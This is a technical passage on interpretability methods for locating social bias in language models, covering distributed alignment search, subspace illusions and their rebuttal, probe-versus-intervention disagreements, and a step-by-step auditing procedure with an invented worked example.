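To show why the rotation is needed, Geiger and colleagues use a network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get the values of two hidden neurons, adds those values and outputs "yes" if the sum exceeds 1.8. The inputs (1, 1) give (0.60, 1.28), which add up to 1.88, so the network outputs "yes". The inputs (0, 1) give (−0.34, 0.94), which add up to 0.60, so it outputs "no".

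Copying the first neuron's value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run leaves the answer at "no", because 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54. If that neuron stored the first input, the answer should have changed to "yes". Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees recovers the two inputs as separate coordinates. Copying the first of these coordinates between the same two runs turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and the answer changes to "yes".

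Geiger and colleagues trained a network to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. They searched the first hidden layer, which had 16 neurons, for one subspace per pair that stored whether the pair matched. The accuracy was 0.88 with one dimension per pair, 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. The best result from swapping individual neurons was 0.73.

A perfect score doesn't prove that the subspace stores the hypothesised variable. In a version of BERT that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, a 256-dimensional subspace scored 1.00 for the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". A second search split this subspace into two parts that stored the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of 0.98. The subspace therefore held the word identities, from which later layers could compute the relation.

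A subspace for "implied gender" could fail in the same way. If it stores the occupation, the swap produces "she" because the rest of the model is now processing "nurse". An auditor can check whether the swap also changes predictions unrelated to gender, such as where the person works.

### Why larger subspaces score better

The three scores for the 16-neuron layer may not show that each variable needs more than one dimension. Geiger and colleagues measured them on the training data and reported the best of three runs, and extra dimensions nearly always help in a search like this. Adding a direction to the subspace doesn't lower the score if the base and source activations barely differ along it or if it has no effect on later layers, so a search with one more dimension can usually do at least as well as before.

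Larger subspaces also give the search more to adjust. Choosing a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space means setting k(d − k) numbers. In GPT-2 small, where d is 768, a single direction takes 767 numbers and a 64-dimensional subspace takes 45,056. A few hundred prompts can't determine that many numbers, so the search may fit chance patterns in those prompts.

The simplest control is to score the subspace on held-out prompts with different occupations and sentence templates. Another is to label the occupations at random and search for a subspace of the same rank that makes the model follow the random labels. If this search fits its training prompts almost as well as the search with the real labels, the real fit at that rank is little evidence about the model.

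Searching an untrained network shows how well the method can score using random structure alone. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on randomly initialised networks that were no better than chance at comparing pairs. The search couldn't raise its score when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. The relevant rank is therefore the smallest one at which the real search clearly beats these controls and adding dimensions no longer improves the held-out score.

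*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, a variant that learns the size of the subspace along with the rotation, so the researcher doesn't have to try each k by hand. The learned size needs the same controls.

### Swaps that use an inactive pathway

A search can also succeed on held-out prompts through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can happen when the swapped direction includes activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The form of DAS that Grant and colleagues describe is meant to keep such activity in a separate subspace.

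A two-neuron version of their argument uses an MLP layer that plays no part in the nurse bias. The first neuron is 1 for "nurse" and −1 for "engineer", but no later layer reads it. Later layers would add twice the second neuron's value to the tilt toward "she", but that neuron is 0 for both words. The activations are therefore (1, 0) for "nurse" and (−1, 0) for "engineer", and the layer adds nothing to the tilt for either word.

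Along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, the nurse activation has a component of 1/√2 and the engineer activation has −1/√2, a difference of √2. Swapping the nurse component into the engineer run adds √2 × v, or (1, 1), which changes the engineer activation to (0, 1). The table compares this with other swaps from "nurse" into "engineer".

| What the researcher swaps | New activation | Tilt added by the layer |
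|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second neuron | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Whole layer | (1, 0) | 0 |

The diagonal swap produces the bias even though the layer doesn't carry it. The first neuron differs between the prompts, and the second can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction disconnected and the second's dormant. They expect this effect to be common in MLP layers that lie between two parts of a circuit. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on later layers.

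Makelov and colleagues found an example in the "Mary and John" name task. GPT-2 small uses the order of the names to decide which one to predict, and they used DAS to search for a direction that carries this order. In the table, the connected part is what remains of a direction after removing the part that later components ignore. For the residual stream, they approximated the connected part by what the name mover heads read. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

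| What the researchers swapped at layer 8 | Fall in the correct name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

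The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP activation slightly favors the correct name. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates. Using 100 dimensions instead of one gave similar results. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

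They also link the problem to fact editing. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, they could closely approximate ROME edits by intervening on one direction, and the intervention relied on a disconnected part. This may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that tracing didn't pick out.

### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a genuine representation may also have a disconnected part. They argue that removing this part can make a good direction fail.

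Their example is a small network from the original paper. For an input x, its hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal, so swapping its value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output to 5. But the connected part of this direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by Wu and colleagues' calculation, swapping along it changes the output to only 1.8.

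This drop depends on the vector's scale. The swap formula requires a vector of length one, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. After rescaling, the swap gives hidden units of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the direction passes. Rescaling therefore removes the drop, contrary to the claim in a footnote of the reply that it would make the drop larger.

The rescaled test also passes (1, 1, 0)/√2, the direction Makelov and colleagues built as an illusion, because the network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. The test therefore doesn't vindicate their use of this network. They acknowledge that the distinction between real and illusory directions is artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden units swaps their roles. Settling the dispute requires evidence from real models.

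Wu and colleagues consider that evidence weak. GPT-2 gets about 92% of the name sentences right, so they regard a swap that changes 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They also object to measuring the fall in the correct name's lead. If its probability drops from 50.5% to 50.25%, the lead halves but the answer stays the same. The warning is fair, but the average lead here was about 3.5 logits, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues add that several components of a circuit often contribute to one signal, and three with effects of this size would change the answer.

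Their objection to the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may only make the model repeat the source prompt's answer. An auditor who learned a direction from "nurse" and "engineer" alone would have the same problem.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, the learned direction in the residual stream scored 70% and the one in the MLP scored 4%, close to the original results. They then searched each attention head in layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0%. The two most important heads together scored less than 20%, and reaching the full score took nearly all the heads. So one direction in the stream can carry information that many heads write. A head that scored 0% may still contribute, since the score counts only changed answers.

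Searching for a bias in the residual stream avoids much of the problem, because everything earlier layers have written at that position passes through it. A researcher who searches inside an MLP layer can check the result by swapping the layer's whole activation. If the bias appears after swapping one direction but not after swapping the whole layer, it probably comes from an inactive pathway. The other possibility is that the layer carries two real signals that normally cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues consider less likely.

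### Keeping only a small subspace

*Logical subspace in LLMs* (Kean and Boix-Adsera, 2026) reverses the usual removal test. Its method, minimal viable subspace (MVS), keeps only k dimensions of the residual stream at one layer and measures how well the model still performs a task. At every token position, it replaces everything outside the subspace with its average over unrelated text, then runs the later layers. MVS learns the subspace by making the modified model's next-word probabilities match the intact model's, and repeats the search for different values of k.

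Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B were tested on logical inference rather than social bias. They had to judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises, answering 1 for valid and 2 for invalid. Two dimensions were enough at layer 22 of Qwen, and one was enough at layer 21 of Gemma. The table gives results averaged over the two models, on test sets with new content, new phrasings and made-up words.

| Test set | Intact | Only the subspace kept | Only the subspace removed |
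|---|---|---|---|
| New content | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| New phrasings | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Made-up words | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

Guessing would give 0.50. Removing the subspace barely changed scores on factual knowledge, working memory or arithmetic, while keeping only the subspace reduced them to chance or below. This is much stronger evidence than steering alone, because the same few dimensions were both sufficient and necessary at that layer.

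The subspace may carry an answer that earlier layers have already computed, so this result doesn't mean that the models reason in one or two dimensions. The answer is either valid or invalid, which takes only one dimension to store, and linear probes could read it almost perfectly at about the same depth. Earlier layers needed more dimensions.

In the last layer tested in Qwen, the subspace seemed to carry only the choice between the labels 1 and 2. Removing it reduced accuracy on factual questions with those labels to 0%, but didn't affect accuracy on the same questions when the labels were A and B. At layer 22, Qwen could still answer factual questions with the labels 1 and 2 after the removal, so the label alone doesn't explain the main result.

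Keeping only the part of an activation that lies in a subspace can also write new values into the activation. In the two-neuron example, keeping only the diagonal part of (1, 0) gives (½, ½), which activates the second neuron and adds a tilt of 1. Kean and Boix-Adsera worked in the residual stream, where this is less likely.

A version for the nurse bias would need a different training goal, such as matching only the log-ratio of "he" to "she". On the logic task, the next word is nearly always 1 or 2, so matching all the next-word probabilities mostly preserves the verdict. But after "The nurse said that", the model might continue with "the", "it" or a name, and a subspace that preserved the probabilities of all of these would need dimensions unrelated to gender. The researcher would also have to test early layers, since one dimension is always enough to preserve the ratio of "he" to "she"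 at the last layer.

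## When a probe and an intervention disagree

A probe might predict an occupation's stereotypical gender almost perfectly from a model's activations, even though deleting the direction the probe uses barely changes the model's balance between "he" and "she". An auditor would conclude either that the bias lies along that direction or that the direction is irrelevant, depending on whether they trusted the probe or the deletion.

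Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, credit amnesic probing with making explicit the distinction between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. Elazar and colleagues (2021) used this method to remove the information a probe had found and measure how the model's behaviour changed. They found that a property could be easy to read without being important for the task. Later work added that the removal must be complete, so that none of the property remains, and selective, so that unrelated information survives.

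### Measuring the gap

Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, express the disagreement as a number:

gap = probe accuracy above chance − normalised intervention effect

Both terms run from 0 to 1, so the gap runs from −1 to 1. A gap near 1 means a probe can decode the property but intervening on it does almost nothing. A gap near 0 is ambiguous because both terms could be high or both low, so researchers should also report each term separately.

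The two terms are also hard to put on a common scale, and the formula doesn't specify how to normalise the intervention effect. Suppose a probe distinguishes two groups of occupations with 95% accuracy, and deleting the probe's direction lowers the tilt toward "she" from 2 to 1.2. The probe's accuracy above chance is 0.45 after subtracting 0.5, or 0.90 after also dividing by the maximum possible gain of 0.5. The deletion removes 0.4 of the original tilt, but if replacing the whole layer lowers the tilt only to 1, the deletion has 0.8 of the largest effect possible at that layer. Depending on these choices, the same measurements give a gap of −0.35, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.50.

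Probe accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, however far apart the two groups are, while the effect of an intervention depends on the size of the edit. The formula is therefore most useful for comparing layers or biases within one experiment that uses the same normalisation throughout.

Hsieh and Lian's own case study, on translation to and from the endangered language Yami, didn't calculate the gap. It compared activation profiles rather than training a probe, and in nine multilingual models these profiles placed Yami near other Austronesian and low-resource languages. Among MLP neurons, the intervention fine-tuned only those that a standard method had labelled language-specific. In the cleanest comparison, this beat fine-tuning the same number of random neurons by 0.29 points on a translation score, with an interval from −0.82 to 1.24. Attention weights could also change in both conditions,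 which Hsieh and Lian acknowledge may have narrowed the difference.

### Why a readable property may seem to have no effect

A probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use for a given prompt. When a model continues "The nurse works at the", its activations may associate the nurse with women, but that association has little bearing on the next word. To show that the model doesn't use a property, a researcher has to remove it completely and find that the output stays the same. The same edit should also change the output on a prompt where the property matters, such as "The nurse said that". If it doesn't, the edit may be too weak.

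Information can appear in a network long before the network uses it. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six Pythia models at eight points in their training. After 1,000 steps, a probe could read the correct answer to simple tasks almost perfectly in every model. The largest model's answers started near chance and became reliable only at the end of training. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, adding the probe's direction to the activations had no more effect than adding a random direction. The models may not have been using the information yet, but this explanation is less convincing for the later stages, when the largest model answered well. The activations' component along the probe's direction also grew by a factor of up to 57, so an added vector of fixed length became relatively smaller, although Xun reports that adding longer vectors worked no better.

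**The edit left copies.** Jiang's refitted probes recovered the answer even after the original probe's direction was removed. A researcher can check for remaining copies by training new probes on the edited activations, preferably both linear and nonlinear. The probes should cover every token position that later layers can read, because attention heads may have copied the information from "nurse" to "that" before the edit. If a new probe succeeds, the researcher has to remove more of the information before drawing a conclusion.

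**Other parts compensated.** A newly trained probe fails just after the edit, but self-repair in later layers keeps the output much the same. To detect this, the researcher saves the outputs of the later heads and MLP layers from an unedited run and inserts them into the edited run, which stops those parts from responding to the edit. Any further fall in the output's bias is the amount they had restored. Freezing every later part also blocks any effect the edited part has through them, so the researcher should also freeze them one at a time.

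A probe and an intervention can disagree because they were applied at different places in the model. For example, once attention heads have copied an occupation's gender to other positions, a probe may still read it at the occupation's own position, but deleting it there leaves the copies in place. The two tests can also use different tensors, such as the residual stream and the queries that a head computes from it. The researcher should run both tests on the same tensor, layer and position, then repeat both at other layers.

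A probe and an intervention can disagree because the probe learned an artefact of the dataset. If most of the female-coded occupations in the training data are hospital jobs, the probe may learn to recognise hospital jobs rather than gender. Deleting the direction it found may then leave the model's pronoun choices unchanged. One check is to test the probe on occupations and sentence templates it has never seen. Another is to assign each occupation a random label and train a new probe on those labels. If the new probe can predict the labels in new sentences about the same occupations, this kind of probe can succeed by memorising words.

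Hai and Li (2026) show in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that an artefact in the training data can worsen a probe's performance. They made gender labels in the training data correlate with whether a sentence described a profession or a personality trait, then tested the probe on balanced data. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC fell from 0.699 without the correlation to 0.615 with a correlation of 0.8. Each figure comes from a single draw of training data, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

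### When the intervention works and the probe fails

Sometimes replacing an activation changes the bias, but a probe can't detect the bias in that activation. The model may store the bias nonlinearly, as in the earlier example where only the product of two coordinates identified female-coded words. A linear probe would miss it, but replacing the whole activation transfers the information whatever its format. Or the researcher may have trained the probe on the wrong token position or on too few examples. A nonlinear probe would distinguish the first case from these two.

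The intervention, rather than the probe, can be misleading. If it works only when it pushes activations outside their natural range, or only through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, the probe's failure to detect the bias may be more informative.

### Nested brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, a task with known rules and no connection to social bias. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, so after "([" the only valid closing bracket is "]". They then tried to read several properties from the activations, including how many brackets were open and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure.

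To choose the right closing bracket, the second layer's attention head put about 98% of its weight on the matching opening bracket. In harder versions of the task, cutting this one link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while cutting a random link lowered it by 1.4. Removing the subspace in which a probe read distance did much less damage, and less than removing random subspaces of the same size:

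| Directions removed (of 64) | Fall in accuracy, probe's subspace | Fall in accuracy, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

The difference is clear up to eight directions. At 16 and 32 directions, the results for the probe's subspace vary by about 45 points on either side of the average, so the comparison is much weaker.

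Sharma and colleagues conclude that a probe can read distance but that the model's predictions don't depend on it in the residual stream. However, the probe can barely read distance. Its predictions correlate with the true distances at only 0.35, and their squared error is larger than that of always predicting the average.

The location of the test also matters. The probe reads the output of the last layer, after the attention head has already found the matching bracket. By then the model only has to output a bracket of the right type, which may be why random directions matter more there. When the researchers instead removed the probe's directions from the head's queries and keys, the weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They accept that these directions take part in the head's computation. But they give no results for random directions in this test, and removing up to 32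 directions could disrupt the head regardless of what those directions encode.

Another of their results seems better explained by leftover copies. A linear probe on the residual stream identified the type of the most recently opened bracket with 100% accuracy, yet removing the direction the probe found had a much smaller effect than cutting the attention link. They take this as evidence that the model uses the information in its attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But the final activation has to specify the bracket's type, or the model couldn't output the right one. A single direction is unlikely to hold all the differences between 20 types, so the deletion probably left most of the information in place. Training a new probe on the edited activations would test this.

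The same kind of model also learned to make verbs agree with their subjects in simple template sentences. In three of four training runs, cutting the link from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the model also carried information about the subject through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when both links were cut. A researcher who had studied only that run and cut only the second-layer link could have wrongly concluded that the model hardly used the subject.

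### True and false statements

Tiwari and colleagues studied a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, again on a task unrelated to social bias. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether factual statements were true. One direction at layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

They then made two rankings of 16,384 sparse autoencoder features, one by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's and one by a gradient-based estimate of how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Twelve features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

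Removing 54 features that ranked highly in both lists flipped 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. With 23 features in each set, averaged over five samples, the figures were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so garbled output doesn't explain the flips. In a test on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", so these features seem to push the model toward saying "True".

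The low overlap suggests that the probe mostly reads features the model ignores, but a comparison of other sets of 16 features casts doubt on this:

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
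| At random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The gradient ranking was meant to find the features the model relies on, but its top features flipped slightly fewer answers than the probe's did. The 12% overlap is therefore between two rankings that both do poorly at identifying what the model uses.

The best set of features depends on how active each feature is, because a feature's contribution to the probe's reading is its alignment multiplied by its activation. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 5 contributes 1. Ranking by alignment alone would put the first feature above the second, even though it contributes much less.

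Deleting the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, about as many as removing the best 16 features, so the direction affects behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues therefore limit their negative conclusion to ranking features only by their alignment with the probe direction. An auditor who listed the features closest to a gender probe's direction could make the same mistake, because some of those features might rarely activate on prompts about nurses.

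### When a bias probe fails

Hai and Li examine when a weak probe is evidence that a model has no social bias. Their answer depends on how far apart the groups' activations are, what share of the texts carries information about the group, how curved the representation is, and how many texts the researcher tests.

They model the two groups as bell-shaped clusters. The separation s is the distance between the clusters' centres relative to the spread within them. A share α of the texts mentions the group, and the rest are neutral texts that fall halfway between the clusters. The highest AUC that any probe can reach is then

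AUC = α²Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the clusters are far apart, both values of Φ are close to 1. With 30% of texts mentioning the group, the formula gives

0.3² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7²/2 = 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755

This follows from comparing pairs of texts, one labelled with each group. In 9% of pairs, both texts mention their group, and the probe ranks them correctly. In 42%, only one does, and the probe still ranks them correctly because the neutral text falls between the clusters. In the other 49%, neither text contains any information about its group, so the probe is right half the time.

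Hai and Li tested this on four GPT-2 models, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for gender, race, religion and age. When 30% of texts mentioned the group, the AUCs were between 0.67 and 0.73, slightly below the maximum possible at that rate, as expected for probes trained on a few hundred texts. When every text mentioned the group, all 24 combinations of model and attribute scored 1.000, even though the estimated separation ranged from about 8 to 40. Near-perfect scores therefore can't show which model represents the groups more distinctly. They would also make the first term of the gap formula identical for all 24 combinations.

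Curvature limits linear probes because these probes measure distance in a straight line. On a sphere of radius 1, two groups at opposite poles are 3.14 apart along the surface but only 2 apart in a straight line. On artificial data with known curvature, the measured limit was close to the predicted one. Nonlinear probes recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, because noise also obscured where each point lay on the surface.

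The number of texts determines whether a low score means anything. If the activations contain no information about the group, the AUC on n₁ texts from one group and n₂ from the other still varies around 0.5, with variance

(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12n₁n₂)

With 50 texts per group, the standard deviation of the AUC is 0.058. Hai and Li multiply it by 1.4 to allow for the extra variation from cross-validation, which gives 0.081. At the usual 5% significance level, the AUC has to exceed about 0.63 to count as a detection. If only 5% of the texts mention the group, the best possible AUC is 0.55, which is below that threshold. An auditor who finds nothing in this case should report that the test was too weak, rather than that the model is unbiased.

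However, these probes detect explicit words such as "man" or "Muslim", and the neutral texts have random labels. The experiments therefore test whether a model represents a group mentioned in the text, not whether it has a stereotype about that group. For the nurse bias, the equivalent of α would be the share of occupations that the model associates with a gender. A probe tested on many occupations without such an association could score poorly even if the model strongly associates nurses with women.

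### Agreement that a test could hardly miss

A probe and an intervention can also appear to agree when the intervention isn't specific enough to reveal a disagreement. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) studied how models respond to language that previous research associates with women, such as "maybe", "we" and "isn't it?". GPT-4 rewrote 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, once with these features and once without. Across four models, the requests with these features generally drew plainer responses, especially for emails and job applications.

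In one of these models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they trained probes to tell the two versions apart. Accuracy was at chance on the word embeddings, rose to 96.2% at layer 1, and peaked at 98.8% at layer 5. The chance result is odd because the versions differ in words that the embeddings should already distinguish. They then replaced each layer's activations with those from the other version and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. The effect was largest in layers 0 to 7, and they conclude that both methods point to the early layers.

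Patching a whole early layer, like patching a whole word embedding, almost amounts to changing the prompt, so its effect should be large wherever the style information sits. The effect also extended well beyond the early layers, where its maximum was 6.57. At layer 22 it was still 5.44, or 83% as large. Probe accuracy also stayed above 96% through the last layer.

The patching score also counts any change in the next word's probability, even one that doesn't make the response plainer. A more specific test would replace only the activation's component along the probe's direction and measure the formality of the response. As a control, the researcher could patch between two rewordings in the same style. Van Koevering and Field steered the model along the probe's direction at layer 5, which produced more hedging, but the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of strengths. This shows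 that the direction can change the style of a response, but not that it makes responses plainer when the user hedges.

When Van Koevering and Field told a model to sign off with a common male or female name, a probe could read the name's gender with 71.7% accuracy, but the name had virtually no effect on the style of the response. They infer that the network encodes this gender without using it. But if the same names appeared in the probe's training and test data, the probe could have recognised individual names rather than gender. The probe was also trained on Llama, while their results on behaviour come from GPT-4 unless they state otherwise, so the disagreement may be between two models rather than between two tests of the same model.

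### Uneven effects on judgments of blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses stronger controls, though it studies judgments of blame rather than demographic bias. The models read a story with a bad outcome and rate a person's responsibility or blame as none, low, medium or high. The researchers trained probes for five factors that affect human judgments, including whether the person acted deliberately and whether they had a duty to prevent the harm. They tested each probe on structured stories from types of scenario it hadn't seen. In the three largest of the five models, most probes also did better than a classifier that used only the story's words, so these probes probably learned more than vocabulary.

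The researchers then steered each model along the probes' directions as it was about to write its rating. They compared the resulting rating with the unedited rating and with the ratings they got by steering along a random direction of equal strength and along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels. An edit passed if, in each comparison, it shifted the rating the expected way on significantly more than half of the questions.

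Intention and obligation were the easiest factors to read, with accuracy approaching 90% in the larger models. They also had the most consistent effects, passing the test for both responsibility and blame in all five models at 60% and 80% of the way through the network. The person's ability to prevent the outcome had the fewest significant effects. Foreknowledge affected both judgments in the Llama models but only responsibility in the Qwen models.

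Of the 50 combinations of model, factor and judgment, 6 passed the intervention test at 20% depth, 33 at 60% and only 9 at the final layer, even though the factors remained easy to read in the later layers. By the final layer, the model has probably already turned the factors into a choice of rating, so changing them there comes too late.

A factor can have an effect and still fail the test. An edit passes only if it moves the rating by at least one full category on more than half of the questions, so an edit that did this on 45% of them would fail. An edit that made "high" much more likely without making it the top choice would also fail. Yu and colleagues' pass-or-fail results therefore can't serve as the intervention term in the gap formula. For the nurse bias, the log-ratio of "he" to "she" would capture these smaller shifts.

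## Using the four tests together to choose an explanation

Each of the four tests can mislead an auditor, usually for different reasons. For example, backup heads can flatten a removal curve, but the rank curve will still fall if the backups write along the same directions. Running several tests on one bias can therefore rule out explanations that no single test could.

### What each explanation predicts

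The table shows the result to expect from each test if a given explanation is true. It assumes that a feature explanation involves one feature, that the first two tests count heads or neurons, and that the other two remove directions from the residual stream. "Either" means the explanation fits both outcomes. If two cells in a row have the same letter, both explanations predict the same result, so the test can't distinguish them.

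| Test | Feature | Subspace | Circuit | No compact explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation effects | Either (a) | Either (a) | Concentrated | Spread out |
| Removal curve | Either (a) | Either (a) | Steep, or flat at first if there are backups (b) | Nearly flat at first (b) |
| Rank curve | Near zero after one direction | Near zero after a few directions | Either | Slow fall, close to the random line |
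| Probe-intervention gap, one direction removed | Small | Large (a) | Either | Large (a) |
| Probe-intervention gap, small subspace removed | Small (a) | Small (a) | Either | Large |

Feature and subspace explanations predict little about how many heads and neurons are involved, because any number of them can write along the same direction. If the auditor counts sparse autoencoder features instead, a feature explanation predicts concentrated effects and a steep removal curve. A circular subspace might still look spread out, because the autoencoder may need many features to cover the circle.

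More than one explanation can be true of the same bias, so the table is better for ruling out explanations than for choosing a single one.

Some results fit every explanation. Chandna and colleagues reason that if a bias is localised in certain edges, removing more of the important edges should lower it further. But a bias spread evenly over 1,000 edges also falls as a researcher removes them, by 10% of its original size for every 100 edges. The useful evidence is how early the bias falls and how much more it falls than when the researcher removes random edges.

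### A procedure

1. Fix the bias score, and split the prompts into one set for choosing components and directions and another for testing them.
2. Choose the units, layers and token positions.
3. Run the cheap tests: a gradient ranking of the components, a probe, and the deletion of one difference-of-means direction.
4. Repeat each intervention on matched random components or directions, and measure general ability and factual gender each time.
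5. Cross out the explanations that the results contradict, then run the test on which the remaining ones differ.

The bias score comes first because the answer can depend on it. *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) studied gender in three sets of word vectors, using the main directions of the differences between paired gendered words. Deleting the first direction removed most of the "direct" bias, which is how far a word leans along the gender direction. It didn't remove the bias on WEAT, a test of how closely groups of words are associated. So the bias in these vectors seems to have rank one on the first score and a higher rank on the second. The rank-one result is also close to circular, since the edit deletes what the score measures.

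The probe and the rank curve have to use the same tensor, which is easy to get wrong. Jiang points out that a block in a Mamba model returns its own output separately from the running total, so an auditor who saves only the total is one block behind. In Pythia models, the last entry in the usual list of hidden states has been through an extra normalisation step.

The layer where a probe works best may be a poor place to intervene. In a Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned to count nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, but deleting its direction there lowered task accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Deleting the probe direction at layer 19 lowered it by 46 points. Several layers can also tie for the best probe accuracy, which leaves the choice of layer to chance. Jiang takes the shallowest layer within half a point of the maximum. If resources allow, an auditor should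 run the less compute-intensive tests at every layer.

As a control, Nadaf divides the effect of removing a random subspace by the effect of removing the chosen one. The ratio should be about 100% if the chosen subspace has no more effect than a random one, and Nadaf's was 0.7%. But that figure comes from a single random subspace. If the chosen subspace is no better than random, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of having a larger effect than all n random ones, which is one in two with one random subspace, one in nine with eight and one in twenty with 19.

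*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) shows why the random-subspace control matters. When subspaces were removed from models answering a personality questionnaire, removing a random subspace of the same rank did as much damage as removing the real one in 6 of 42 comparisons. The paper also warns that an edit will seem to do nothing if it pushes an answer toward an end of the scale that the answer has already reached.

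### A worked case with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor studies the nurse bias in a model with 1,024 attention heads and gets the results below. All the numbers are invented.

| Measurement | Result | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the summed mediation effect in the top 8 heads | 70% | – |
| Fall in bias, 8 heads removed | 20% | 3% |
| Fall in bias, 1 direction removed | 35% | – |
| Fall in bias, 8 directions removed | 85% | 4% |
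| New probe after 8 directions removed | At chance | – |

Eight of the 1,024 heads have 70% of the mediation effect, which looks like a small circuit, but removing those eight leaves 80% of the bias. The two figures are compatible because the 70% is a share of the summed single-head effects, while the 80% is a share of the whole bias. If the single-head effects all have the same sign and add up, the eight heads account for 20% of the bias, and all 1,024 would account for 20/0.7, or about 29%. The other 71% would not appear in single-head tests, perhaps because backups hide it or because it doesn't pass through the heads. Alternatively, the single-head effects may add up to the whole bias, with other heads compensating when all eight are removed. In both cases, the eight heads can't fully explain the bias.

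The rank curve is evidence for a compact explanation, because removing eight directions had about 21 times the effect of removing eight random ones. It is also evidence against a single feature, since 65% of the bias remained after one direction was removed. If the original probe's normalised accuracy above chance was 0.90, the probe-intervention gap is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 after one deletion and 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 after eight. A subspace explanation predicts this drop from a large gap to a small one.

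The new probe performs at chance, so no linear copy of the property remains at that layer and position. The remaining 15% of the bias may come from a nonlinear trace of the property, another position or a later layer.

Removing the subspace lowers the bias by 85% and removing the eight heads lowers it by 20%, so at least 65% of the bias must pass through the subspace without depending on those heads. The best explanation is therefore a low-rank subspace that many heads can write to. MLP layers might supply some of the signal instead. To check, the auditor can delete the subspace only from what the other 1,016 heads write. If most of the remaining bias disappears, those heads are its main source.

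Eight is an upper limit on the rank. If the auditor found the directions with iterative nullspace projection, a better search might find that two or three are enough. The first direction removed 35%, and the other seven removed 50% in total, an average of about 7% each. The subspace could therefore consist of one strong feature and several weaker ones. To check, the auditor would have to look at what the individual directions represent.

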